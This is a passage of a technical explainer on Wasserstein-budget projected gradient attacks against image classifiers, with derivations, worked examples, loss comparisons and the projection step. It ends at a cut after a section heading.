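# Projected gradient attacks under a Wasserstein budget

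## A perturbation budget shared across a whole dataset

A projected gradient attack tests how easily small changes to its inputs can mislead a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier. The attack changes the inputs in small steps, each in the direction that raises the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are), and after each step it moves them back inside an allowed region. Usually each input has its own region. Under a Wasserstein budget, there is one region for the whole dataset, so the inputs share the budget and an attacker can change one image a lot while leaving another alone. The budget is measured in Wasserstein distance, which is how much movement it takes to turn one collection of points into another. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built an attack of this kind, Wasserstein projected gradient descent (W-PGD), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of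 neural networks*.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary projected gradient descent

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. In one batch, AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

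In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute much of this to arithmetic in high dimensions. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results. Raising each value by δ where its weight is positive and lowering it by δ where its weight is negative increases the sum by δ × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If δ is 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale) and m is 0.01, the sum rises by about 0.96, although each value changes by only about 3% of its range.

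Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds to the image the perturbation

$$\eta = \delta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where J is the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the image and y its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. A change of 0.007 per value, one step of an 8-bit image, was enough to flip the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong classifier in 2014. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, δ = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

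FGSM takes one long step and relies on the gradient at the starting point, which may be a poor guide further out. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, favoured many short steps, a method known as projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

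Here α is the step size, S is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside x + S to the nearest point inside it. If S allows each pixel value to change by at most δ, the projection clips each value to within δ of its original. With δ = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can reach 0.53 in three steps. A fourth step takes it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. If S instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to δ, the projection shortens any longer change to length δ and keeps its direction.

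Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients would not do much better. Their hardened network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, which was a record in 2017. In 2023 Bai and colleagues listed networks that kept more than 65% at δ = 8/255 against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

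All of these methods share a *pointwise threat model*, in which the attacker may move each input by at most δ, regardless of how far the others move. If a tenth of δ is enough to attack one image successfully, the attacker cannot use the remainder on another image that requires slightly more than δ, so the second image is safe.

### Measuring how far one dataset lies from another

A shared budget requires a single number for the distance between the clean dataset and a perturbed one. When the two contain equally many points, the recipe is to pair every clean point with one perturbed point, average the p-th powers of the distances within the pairs, take the p-th root, and choose the pairing that makes the result smallest:

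$$W_p = \min_{\sigma}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d\big(x_i, x'_{\sigma(i)}\big)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

This minimum over all one-to-one pairings σ is the Wasserstein distance of order p, and the pairing that attains it is the optimal matching, or transport map, T. For p = ∞, the largest distance within a pair replaces the average.

An example with three points on a line can be worked by hand. Let the clean points be 0, 2 and 6, and the perturbed points 1, 3 and 10. There are six ways to pair the clean points with the perturbed points.

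| 0 goes to | 2 goes to | 6 goes to | Distances | Average (p = 1) | Root mean square (p = 2) | Largest (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 3, 1, 4 | 2.67 | 2.94 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 1, 8, 3 | 4.00 | 4.97 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 10, 1, 3 | 4.67 | 6.06 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 3, 8, 5 | 5.33 | 5.72 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 10, 1, 5 | 5.33 | 6.48 | 10 |

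The top row has the smallest value in each of the last three columns, tied in the last. So the distance between these two sets is 2 at order 1, about 2.45 at order 2, and 4 at order ∞. The distance rises with p because higher powers give more weight to the one long move.

The order p can also change which pairing is optimal. Take clean points 0 and 1 and perturbed points 1 and 2. One can move both points by 1, or leave the point at 1 in place and move the other by 2. The two options tie at p = 1, but at p = 2 the two short moves give a smaller distance. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, shows the same effect on two clouds of points in the plane, where changing p rearranges the whole matching and larger values suppress the longest links.

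A one-to-one pairing makes sense only for sets of equal size whose points all carry equal weight. The general definition uses a *coupling*, which for finite sets is a table of how much weight moves from each clean point to each perturbed point. Its rows must sum to the clean weights and its columns to the perturbed weights, so a clean point may split its weight among several perturbed points. For two equal-sized, equally weighted sets, allowing such splits does not lower the minimum transport cost at finite p. The cost is a linear function of the table, so some corner of the set of allowed tables attains the minimum, and Birkhoff proved in 1946 that these corners correspond to the one-to-one pairings. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) give this argument in *Computational Optimal Transport*.

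W_p, which is defined through couplings, is a metric on distributions with a finite p-th moment. It is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and satisfies the triangle inequality (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

In the attacks considered here, each point is a whole image. "Wasserstein attack" is also the name of a different method, which treats a single image as the distribution and moves brightness between pixels.

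### The ball around the clean data

The *empirical distribution* P of a test set puts weight 1/n on each of its n labelled images. The Wasserstein ball of radius δ is the set of all distributions within distance δ of it:

$$B_\delta(P) = \{Q : W_p(P, Q) \le \delta\}.$$

Under the *distributional threat model*, the attacker may replace the clean dataset with any distribution in this ball. The perturbed set 1, 3, 10 from the example is inside the ball of radius 2.5 at orders 1 and 2. It is outside the ball at order ∞ because the move from 6 to 10 covers a distance of 4, and no single move may exceed 2.5.

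The points in a labelled dataset are pairs (x, y), so the distance d between two of them has to cover labels as well as pixels. Bai and colleagues use

$$d\big((x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2)\big) = \|x_1-x_2\| + \infty\cdot\mathbb 1\{y_1\neq y_2\},$$

which makes a change of label infinitely expensive. Without that term an attacker could "fool" a classifier by leaving the picture of a cat untouched and relabelling it as a dog. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, adopt the same label-preserving cost, and allow the clean images to carry unequal weights.

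Labels also restrict the matching, since a clean cat can pair only with a perturbed cat. Suppose that in the example the clean points 0 and 6 are cats and 2 is a dog, and that the attacker has moved 0 to 3, 2 to 1 and 6 to 10. The smallest-distance pairing in the table would match the cat at 0 with the dog at 1, which isn't allowed because their labels differ. The best allowed pairing is in the second row. It raises the order-2 distance from 2.45 to 2.94, so the perturbed points are no longer inside the ball of radius 2.5.

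Two indices, p and r, remain to be chosen. Bai and colleagues explain that p governs how differently the attacker may treat separate images, and r does the same for separate pixels. The index r selects the norm that measures distance within one image. At r = ∞ the distance is the largest change to any pixel value, and at r = 2 it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing a third of the values in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 each gives a distance of 4/255 at r = ∞ but about 1/2 at r = 2, so a value of δ is hard to interpret without knowing r.

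The order p governs how unevenly the attacker may spread the budget over the images. If the attacker moves image i by a distance dᵢ, a sufficient condition for staying in the ball is

$$d_1^p + d_2^p + \dots + d_n^p \le n\,\delta^p.$$

At a fixed δ, lowering p enlarges the set of perturbations available to the attacker, because W_p is an average and lower orders penalize long moves less. Lowering r shrinks that set, because the norm within an image sums the pixel changes without averaging them.

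### Why a shared budget makes the attacker stronger

At p = ∞, a distribution lies in the ball when some coupling moves no weight further than δ. This is the pointwise rule, so each point has its own budget of δ instead of sharing one with the rest of the dataset. If r is also ∞, W-PGD reduces to FGSM with one step and to ordinary PGD with several.

For finite p, Staib and Jegelka (2017) proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* that the distributional attacker can raise the expected loss at least as high as the pointwise attacker with the same δ. Suppose the pointwise attacker moves every image to the worst point within δ of it. This pairs each clean image with a perturbed one at most δ away, so the average p-th power of the distances is at most δᵖ. The Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the minimum of this average over all pairings,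 so it is also at most δ. The perturbed dataset therefore lies in the Wasserstein ball, and the distributional attacker can choose it too.

How much an attacker gains from sharing the budget depends on the classifier. Suppose four correctly classified images lie at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 from their nearest misclassified points. With δ = 0.5, a pointwise attacker flips the first two, and accuracy falls to 50%. With a shared budget and p = 2, the squared distances can total 4 × 0.5² = 1. Flipping the first three images takes 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56, so accuracy falls to 25%. The attacker can move the third image further than 0.5 because the first two need less than 0.5 each and the fourth, which is out of reach, is left unchanged.

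This advantage fades as p grows. At p = 7 the first three images still fit within the allowance. At p = 8 the third alone would use 0.0168, more than the total of 0.0156, so only two fit again. Staib and Jegelka saw a similar pattern when training on MNIST with a global budget of 0.1. Their algorithm assigned the training images individual budgets that were spread out at p = 2 and bunched around 0.1 by p = 7.

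Bai and colleagues call the distributional threat model "strictly stronger" for finite p, citing a proposition by Staib and Jegelka that establishes only that it is at least as strong. The strength can be equal. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input loses no accuracy under either threat model. For the trained networks that people test, we should expect a gap, because images differ so much in how close they are to being misclassified.

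A finite p also means that only the total budget limits how far a single image can move. One image can move as far as n^(1/p) × δ if all the others stay put. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with p = 2, r = ∞ and δ = 8/255, the squared distances can add up to 10,000 × (8/255)² ≈ 9.8. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no image can move further than 1, and the attacker could replace nine images with entirely different pictures. This would be an inefficient use of the budget, but it shows that a δ that guarantees barely visible changes in the pointwise model doesn't guarantee them for an individual image here.

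The worst distribution in the ball may have to split one image's weight between two destinations, whereas a gradient attack moves each image whole. Staib and Jegelka, simplifying a result of Gao and Kleywegt, show that this restriction lowers the average loss an attacker can achieve by at most LD/n, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the input, D is the furthest any point moves, and n is the number of images. L can be large for a deep network, so the bound is useful mainly when n is also large.

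### Where the idea came from

The Wasserstein ball predates its use against neural networks and comes from distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research that looks for decisions that perform well under the worst probability distribution in some plausible set. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Sets built from means and variances are loose, since very different distributions can share both. Later researchers therefore used a neighbourhood around the observed data, and Pflug and Wozabal (2007) were the first to define it by transport cost, in a portfolio selection problem.

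In symbols, the field solves a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in B_\delta(P)}\ \mathbb E_Q\big[J(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Someone training a robust model needs both layers. An attack on a finished model is the inner maximum alone, with θ held fixed.

Transport cost suits this purpose better than some other measures of difference between distributions. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a dataset in which every image has changed slightly is infinitely far from the original, because the two have no points in common. Under the Wasserstein distance, distributions can be close without overlapping, which Bai and colleagues give as a key reason for using it.

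Two groups applied the Wasserstein ball to deep networks in parallel in 2017. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, penalized the adversary for movement instead of setting a hard limit. Staib and Jegelka kept the hard limit. They considered projected gradient ascent on the whole dataset at once, which is close to what W-PGD later did, but judged the projections hard to implement on a GPU. So they wrote an algorithm that updates one small batch of images at a time.

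Both papers were about training. Bai and colleagues believe that even researchers who used distributional threat models to motivate their training methods tested the resulting networks with classical pointwise attacks. They don't document this case by case, but Staib and Jegelka's experiments fit the description. Staib and Jegelka trained their main networks against an order-2 distributional adversary, then tested them with an iterated version of FGSM. The network trained against that same pointwise attack performed best. Staib and Jegelka suggested that their optimization might have fallen short, or that the distributional model might tolerate more pointwise loss in exchange for resisting a stronger adversary. A pointwise test can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure resistance to the stronger adversary.

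Bai and colleagues ran their distributional attack on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist pointwise attacks. With r = ∞ and δ = 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under the pointwise AutoAttack and 45.46% under W-PGD at p = 2. With r = 2 and δ = 1/2, the averages were 75.78% and 61.69%.

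## Choosing the gradient step and the loss

In ordinary PGD, the attacker only chooses how each image's pixels change at each step, but under a shared budget the attacker must also decide how far each image moves compared with the others. For very small moves, both problems have an exact solution, and Bai and colleagues based W-PGD on it. The solution depends on the gradient of the loss at every image, so the choice of loss determines which images receive the budget.

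### Deriving the step

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at image i, and zᵢ the change that the attacker makes to that image. If the change is small, the loss there rises by about ⟨gᵢ, zᵢ⟩, the sum over all pixel values of gradient times change. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\langle g_i,z_i\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|z_i\|^p\le\delta^p.$$

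The constraint is the sufficient condition from the previous section for staying inside the Wasserstein ball.

Hölder's inequality bounds a sum of products by a product of two norms. Applying it twice solves the problem. The first application is within a single image:

$$\langle g,z\rangle\le\|g\|_*\,\|z\|.$$

The norm ‖z‖ is the one that measures distance between images, with index r. The *dual norm* ‖g‖\* has the index s for which 1/r + 1/s = 1. At r = ∞ it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, and at r = 2 it is the Euclidean length. The two sides are equal when z points in the direction h(g), a vector of length 1 that satisfies ⟨h(g), g⟩ = ‖g‖\*. Its entries are

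$$h(g)_j=\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\left(\frac{|g_j|}{\|g\|_s}\right)^{s-1}.$$

So h(g) is sign(g) at r = ∞ and g/‖g‖₂ at r = 2. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) gives this formula without the division by ‖g‖ₛ. The omission has no effect at r = ∞, the case the paper uses, but at r = 2 the formula would return g itself instead of a vector of length 1.

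With the directions settled, only the distances dᵢ = ‖zᵢ‖ remain. The second application of Hölder's inequality is across the images, with 1/p + 1/q = 1:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|_*\,d_i\ \le\ \underbrace{\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|_*^q\right)^{1/q}}_{\Upsilon}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d_i^p\right)^{1/p}\le\ \Upsilon\,\delta.$$

The first factor, Υ, is the *sensitivity* of the average loss. The two sides of the first inequality are equal when dᵢᵖ is proportional to ‖gᵢ‖\*^q, which makes dᵢ proportional to ‖gᵢ‖\* raised to the power q/p. Since q/p = q − 1, and the attacker wants to use the whole budget, the best displacement is

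$$z_i=\delta\,h(g_i)\left(\frac{\|g_i\|_*}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}.$$

Image i takes a share of the total budget equal to ‖gᵢ‖\*^q divided by the sum of that quantity over all images.

### Four inputs, worked through

Suppose four inputs have gradient norms 1, 1, 2 and 4, and δ = 0.1. At p = 2, q is also 2, and Υ is the square root of (1 + 1 + 4 + 16)/4, or about 2.35. The first input moves by 0.1 × 1/2.35 ≈ 0.043. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p.

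| p | q | Υ | Move, norm 1 (each) | Move, norm 2 | Move, norm 4 | Predicted rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.64 | 0.014 | 0.057 | 0.229 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.35 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.171 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.12 | 0.078 | 0.098 | 0.124 | 0.212 |
| ∞ | 1 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

At p = 2 the steepest input takes 16/22 of the budget, or 73%, and the predicted rise is 17% larger than at p = ∞. The rise is larger only because the gradient norms differ. If all four norms were equal, Υ would be the same for every p and each input would move by 0.1.

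At p = ∞ the exponent q − 1 is zero, so the size of the gradient drops out and every image with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly δ. If r is ∞ as well, h(g) is sign(g) and the displacement is δ sign(g), which is the fast gradient sign method. Bai and colleagues tested the four combinations of 2 and ∞, for which the one-step displacements are:

| | r = ∞ | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | δ sign(g) | δ g/‖g‖₂ |
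| p = 2 | δ sign(g) ‖g‖₁/Υ | δ g/Υ |

The bottom right entry is plain gradient ascent with one scale factor for the whole dataset. The bottom left entry is FGSM with a step size that varies by image.

W-PGD takes many such steps, with a step size α in place of δ:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_\delta\!\left(x^t+\alpha\,h(g^t)\left(\frac{\|g^t\|_*}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}\right).$$

Here gᵗ is the gradient at the current perturbed image, and proj_δ is the projection that returns the dataset to the ball. He and colleagues recompute Υ at every step, which keeps the p-th-power average of the moves in each step equal to α even when the gradients grow or shrink during the attack.

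### What the sensitivity theorem guarantees

The derivation treats the loss as a straight line around each image. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, proved that this is accurate for small budgets, and Bai and colleagues adapted their result to classifiers. Let V(δ) be the highest average loss that any distribution in the Wasserstein ball can produce. Bai and colleagues assume that the loss is *Lipschitz*, which means that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Then

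$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta),$$

where o(δ) stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with δ as δ shrinks to zero. The theorem has a second part: displacing every image by the formula above produces an average loss within o(δ) of V(δ). So for a small enough budget, no other attack in the ball can do noticeably better than this single step.

This also holds at finite p > 1, even though the attacker can then move a little weight a very long way, to places where the starting gradient doesn't predict the loss. Weight that travels further than a fixed distance η adds at most δ(δ/η)^(p−1) to the average distance moved, which is negligible compared with δ. If the loss is Lipschitz, the gain from that weight is negligible too. At p = 1 the exponent is zero and the argument fails, because the attacker can use the entire budget on distant jumps.

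Bartl and colleagues assume more than a Lipschitz bound, and some of their conditions fail for image classifiers:

- They require a continuous gradient. Networks built from piecewise linear units have kinks, where the gradient jumps. This matters only if an image lies exactly on a kink.
- They require the dual norm to be strictly convex, which holds for every s > 1. At r = ∞, the most common choice in image attacks, s is 1 and the condition fails. The practical consequence is small: if one entry of the gradient is zero, h(g) is no longer unique, but every valid choice gives the same first-order rise.
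- They require that none of the data lie on the edge of the permitted region. A photograph with a fully white pixel does lie there, since the pixel's value can't rise above 1. Part of the computed step may then be unavailable, and Υ overstates what the attacker can achieve.

Bartl and colleagues write ‖·‖ for the gradient's norm and ‖·‖\* for the distance, the reverse of the notation here.

W-PGD moves each image whole, which also weakens the attack only slightly when the budget is small. In their analysis, He and colleagues proved that an attacker loses only o(δ) by moving every point whole and counting each point's distance from its own starting position against the budget. The bound from Staib and Jegelka in the previous section becomes tight as the number of images grows, whereas this one holds for a fixed dataset as the budget shrinks.

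None of these results specify how small δ has to be, but experiments by He and colleagues give a sense of it. They attacked neural networks that trade to offset the risk of a financial option, and reported the loss at several budgets. The third column of the table extrapolates linearly from their first two values.

| δ | Loss under W-PGD | Straight line through the first two values |
|---|---|---|
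| 0 | 1.928 | 1.928 |
| 0.01 | 1.964 | 1.964 |
| 0.03 | 2.043 | 2.037 |
| 0.1 | 2.437 | 2.290 |
| 0.3 | 4.515 | 3.014 |
| 0.5 | 7.541 | 3.738 |

The line is nearly exact at 0.03, but it accounts for 71% of the rise at 0.1 and only about a third at 0.5. Image classifiers show the same pattern. Bai and colleagues report that for most of the networks they tested, the linear approximation no longer holds at a pointwise budget of 8/255, the standard for CIFAR-10, and underestimates the worst-case loss there. The theorem therefore justifies the form of each small step in W-PGD but doesn't guarantee that fifty steps reach the worst distribution in the ball.

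Bai and colleagues also use a version of the theorem for larger budgets in one of their proofs. If the attacker has a worst-case distribution at radius δ, a little extra budget ε raises the worst-case loss by about ε times Υ, where Υ is computed at that distribution. If there are several worst-case distributions, the largest Υ is used. This supports recomputing the gradients as the attack proceeds, but an attack that has stopped at a local maximum doesn't meet the condition of having a worst-case distribution.

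The linear formula ignores curvature. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives the next term in the expansion. For an ordinary average loss, this term is δ²/2 times the average curvature along the first-order displacement (scaled to unit budget), so the attacker can compute it without a new search. In the paper's numerical example, the linear approximation is clearly off once the radius exceeds 0.25, while the second-order one remains good. The proof requires a data distribution in which no single point carries positive weight, a gradient that stays away from zero, and, for an average loss, strong concavity. A test set consists entirely of points with positive weight, and a neural network's loss is not concave in general, so the term indicates where W-PGD's error comes from but is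 not a usable correction.

Bartl and colleagues proposed Υ as a measure of a network's robustness because computing it requires one gradient per input and no search for adversarial examples. But the peculiarities of the loss affect both Υ and the attack.

### Why the loss matters more under a shared budget

Pushing an already misclassified image further into error doesn't lower accuracy any further. This doesn't weaken a pointwise attack, because each image has its own budget. Under a shared budget, however, it uses up movement that could have made the model misclassify a different image.

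The usual training loss directs the budget to exactly the wrong images. A classifier produces a score, or *logit*, for each class and answers with the highest. If z is the list of scores and y the correct class, the *cross-entropy* loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(z,y)=-\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With two classes this equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the correct score exceeds the other. The loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m) as the margin grows. This rate is close to 0 for confident correct answers and close to 1 for confident errors.

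Suppose four images have margins 4, 2, 1 and −2, so that only the last is misclassified, and a given pixel change shifts all four margins equally. Their gradient norms are then in the ratio 0.018 : 0.119 : 0.269 : 0.881. At p = 2, each image's share of the budget is proportional to the square of its gradient norm, so the misclassified image gets 90%. The image with margin 1, which is the easiest to flip, gets about 8%.

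Cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the scores, even though the scale doesn't affect the classifier's answers. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is 0.14. Multiplying all the scores by ten reduces it to about two billionths, and the gradient almost vanishes. A network could therefore have a tiny Υ without being any harder to fool.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, designed a loss without this defect, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR):

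$$\mathrm{DLR}(z,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves DLR unchanged. It lies between −1 and 0 on correctly classified images and is positive on misclassified ones. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 it is −0.5 if the first class is correct, 0.5 if the second is, and 1 if the third is.

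DLR has no upper limit on misclassified images when there are more than three classes. If the three highest scores are 5, 4.5 and 4, and the correct class has a score of 0, DLR is 5/1 = 5. Raising the third-highest score to 4.1 increases DLR by about 0.56, to 5/0.9 ≈ 5.56, although the image was already misclassified. By comparison, moving a correctly classified image from a DLR of −0.3 to the decision boundary raises the loss by only 0.3.

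Bai and colleagues therefore cut off the positive part. Their *rectified* version, ReDLR, is

$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(z,y)=\min\{\mathrm{DLR}(z,y),\,0\}.$$

This loss equals DLR on correctly classified images and zero on all others. A misclassified image therefore has zero gradient, and the update formula doesn't move it. This includes images that cross the decision boundary during the attack, so later gradient steps move only the images that the network still classifies correctly.

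ReDLR isn't perfectly suited to the theorem because it isn't Lipschitz near points where the three highest scores are equal. When these scores are almost equal, a tiny change in them can move the ratio anywhere between −1 and 0.

### How the losses compare on CIFAR-10

Bai and colleagues ran W-PGD at p = 2 with each of the three losses on networks from RobustBench. The table shows the average accuracies under cross-entropy and DLR, along with the figures already given for AutoAttack and for W-PGD with ReDLR. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

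| Norm and budget | AutoAttack (pointwise) | W-PGD, cross-entropy | W-PGD, DLR | W-PGD, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = ∞, δ = 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| r = 2, δ = 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

The distributional attacker has every option the pointwise attacker has, so the best distributional attack must leave accuracy at or below AutoAttack's figure. In the first row, W-PGD leaves accuracy 3.7 percentage points above that figure with cross-entropy and 21.3 points above it with DLR, so both attacks are at least that far from the best one. In the second row, cross-entropy does slightly better than AutoAttack and DLR still does worse. AutoAttack includes PGD variants that use cross-entropy and DLR, so these losses work well when each image has its own budget.

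DLR and ReDLR give the cleanest comparison in the table because they are identical on every correctly classified image. ReDLR sets the loss to zero on the rest, which lowers accuracy by 33.5 points in the first row and 17 in the second. This is strong evidence that unrectified attacks waste most of their budget on images that are already misclassified. The contribution of the ratio in DLR is less clear, because Bai and colleagues' comparison does not include a rectified cross-entropy, which would separate the effect of the cut-off from that of the ratio.

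Measured accuracy can also depend heavily on the attack. An evaluation using only W-PGD with DLR would have put these networks at 79% accuracy under a threat that reduces it to 45.46% or less.

### No smooth loss ranks models reliably

Even with ReDLR, a higher average loss doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Suppose the attacker can use the last of the budget either to raise one image's loss from −0.2 to 0, which causes a misclassification, or to raise another's from −0.9 to −0.4, which doesn't. The second option raises the average loss more but has no effect on accuracy.

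Le and colleagues proved that almost every loss has a problem of this kind. They compare two ways of ranking classifiers: by the highest average loss in the Wasserstein ball, and by the highest error rate in the same ball. They ask which losses produce the same ranking for every dataset, every radius and every pair of classifiers. The answer, for every order p from 1 to ∞, is only those of the form

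$$\ell(y,z)=b_y+a\cdot\mathbb 1\{\text{the answer is wrong}\},\qquad a>0.$$

This is the *zero-one loss* (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) multiplied by a positive constant, plus an offset that depends only on the correct label. The attacker can't change labels, so the offset adds the same amount to every classifier's loss and can be ignored.

Such a loss has to be constant over all correct answers. Le and colleagues show why with a two-class classifier that outputs the scores (t, 0) for every input, where the first class is correct. For any t > 0, the classifier is right and no perturbation can change its answer. Yet its cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−t)), which is 0.64 at t = 0.1 and 0.05 at t = 3. Its margin loss, which is the other score minus the correct one, is −t. Both losses make the classifier with t = 3 look better than the one with t = 0.1, although the two classifiers have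 the same robust accuracy.

A less accurate classifier can have a lower average cross-entropy than a more accurate one. Suppose ten images all belong to the first class. Classifier A gives nine of them the scores (3, 0) and the tenth the scores (0, 1), so it gets one wrong. Classifier B gives all ten the scores (0.1, 0) and gets none wrong. The average cross-entropy is nonetheless 0.18 for A and 0.64 for B. To extend this argument to a positive attack radius, Le and colleagues place the inputs far apart and keep the scores constant in a ball around each. At p = ∞, no permitted move then changes an input's scores.

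Their second theorem shows how bad the reversal can be. For cross-entropy, margin loss, DLR and several other losses, and at every positive radius, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one has zero robust error and the other has robust error arbitrarily close to 100%, yet the second has the lower worst-case loss. Cross-entropy with ten classes gives a simple example. A classifier that always gives the correct class a logit of 0.01 and the other nine classes 0 makes no errors and has a loss of 2.29. One that always gives the correct class 0, a single rival 0.01 and the remaining classes very low logits is always wrong, but its loss is only 0.70.

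ReDLR also meets the second theorem's conditions, because its value is 0 on every error and can be arbitrarily close to 0 on correct answers. It meets half of the first theorem's conditions by being constant on errors, which is the half that matters most for not wasting budget. The other half is being constant on correct answers, and a gradient attack can't use a loss like that because the gradient would be zero at every correctly classified image away from the decision boundary, so the attack would never start.

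These are existence results over all possible classifiers and datasets, so they don't establish how often trained networks are affected. On the CIFAR-10 test set, Le and colleagues compared a reference network with eight others, using approximate worst-case values. One of the eight had both a higher robust accuracy and a higher cross-entropy loss than the reference at every order they tried (1, 2 and ∞). They also found single images for which the ranking reverses completely, but selected those images for that purpose.

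Despite the theorems, the accuracy figures from W-PGD are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy whichever loss guided the steps, because the tester computes them by counting wrong answers after the attack. The bounds may be loose, however. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Robey and colleagues that maximizing cross-entropy can fail to find a misclassified input even when one is within reach. In the ten-class example, if both sets of scores were reachable from the same image, an attacker who maximized cross-entropy would choose the one with a loss of 2.29, where the answer is still correct. DLR and ReDLR avoid this failure because they are higher at any misclassified point than at any correctly classified one. But an attacker can't use them to choose correctly between images that draw on the same budget. Le and colleagues' own attack, WDA, therefore uses a surrogate loss only to find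 candidate points, and then allocates the budget among them by counting errors directly.

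## Projecting back into the ball along the transport map

A gradient step can move the dataset outside the Wasserstein ball, and the attacker then has to project it back. *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance and the Wasserstein Projection Problem* (2025) defines a projection of a distribution onto a set as a member of the set at the smallest possible Wasserstein distance from that distribution. Finding a projection can be hard for a general set, but for a ball the attacker only has to match clean points to perturbed points optimally and then shorten every displacement by the same factor.

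### The procedure

Bai and colleagues describe the projection as pushing the images back along geodesics, the shortest paths between distributions, with any off-the-shelf transport solver. With one correction to their printed formula, explained below, the steps are:

1. For each label, compute the cost ‖xᵢ − x′ⱼ‖ᵖ of moving each clean point xᵢ with that label to each perturbed point x′ⱼ with the same label.
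2. Within each label, find the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost. Together these assignments form the optimal matching T.
3. Compute the distance over the whole dataset:
$$d=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|T(x_i)-x_i\|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$
4. If d ≤ δ, keep the perturbed set as it is. If d > δ, replace it with the points
$$x_i+\frac{\delta}{d}\,\big(T(x_i)-x_i\big),$$
each with the label of xᵢ.

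At p = ∞, step 2 minimizes the largest distance instead of the total cost, and d is that largest distance.

The attacker can match each label separately because matching points across labels has infinite transport cost. The attack never changes a label, so every class has as many perturbed points as clean ones. The distance in step 3, however, covers all labels together, because they share one budget. In the example from the first section, the attacker moves the cats at 0 and 6 to 3 and 10, and the dog at 2 to 1. At p = 2, d is 2.94. With δ = 1 the factor is 0.34, and the three points end up at 1.02, 7.36 and 1.66. The dog's displacement shrinks too, although it was only 1. Computing a separate distance for each label would leave the dog at 1 and shrink only the cats' moves. That result is also in the ball, but it isn't a projection, because it is 2.07 away from the perturbed set and the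 shared factor gives a point only 1.94 away.

### Two points that trade places

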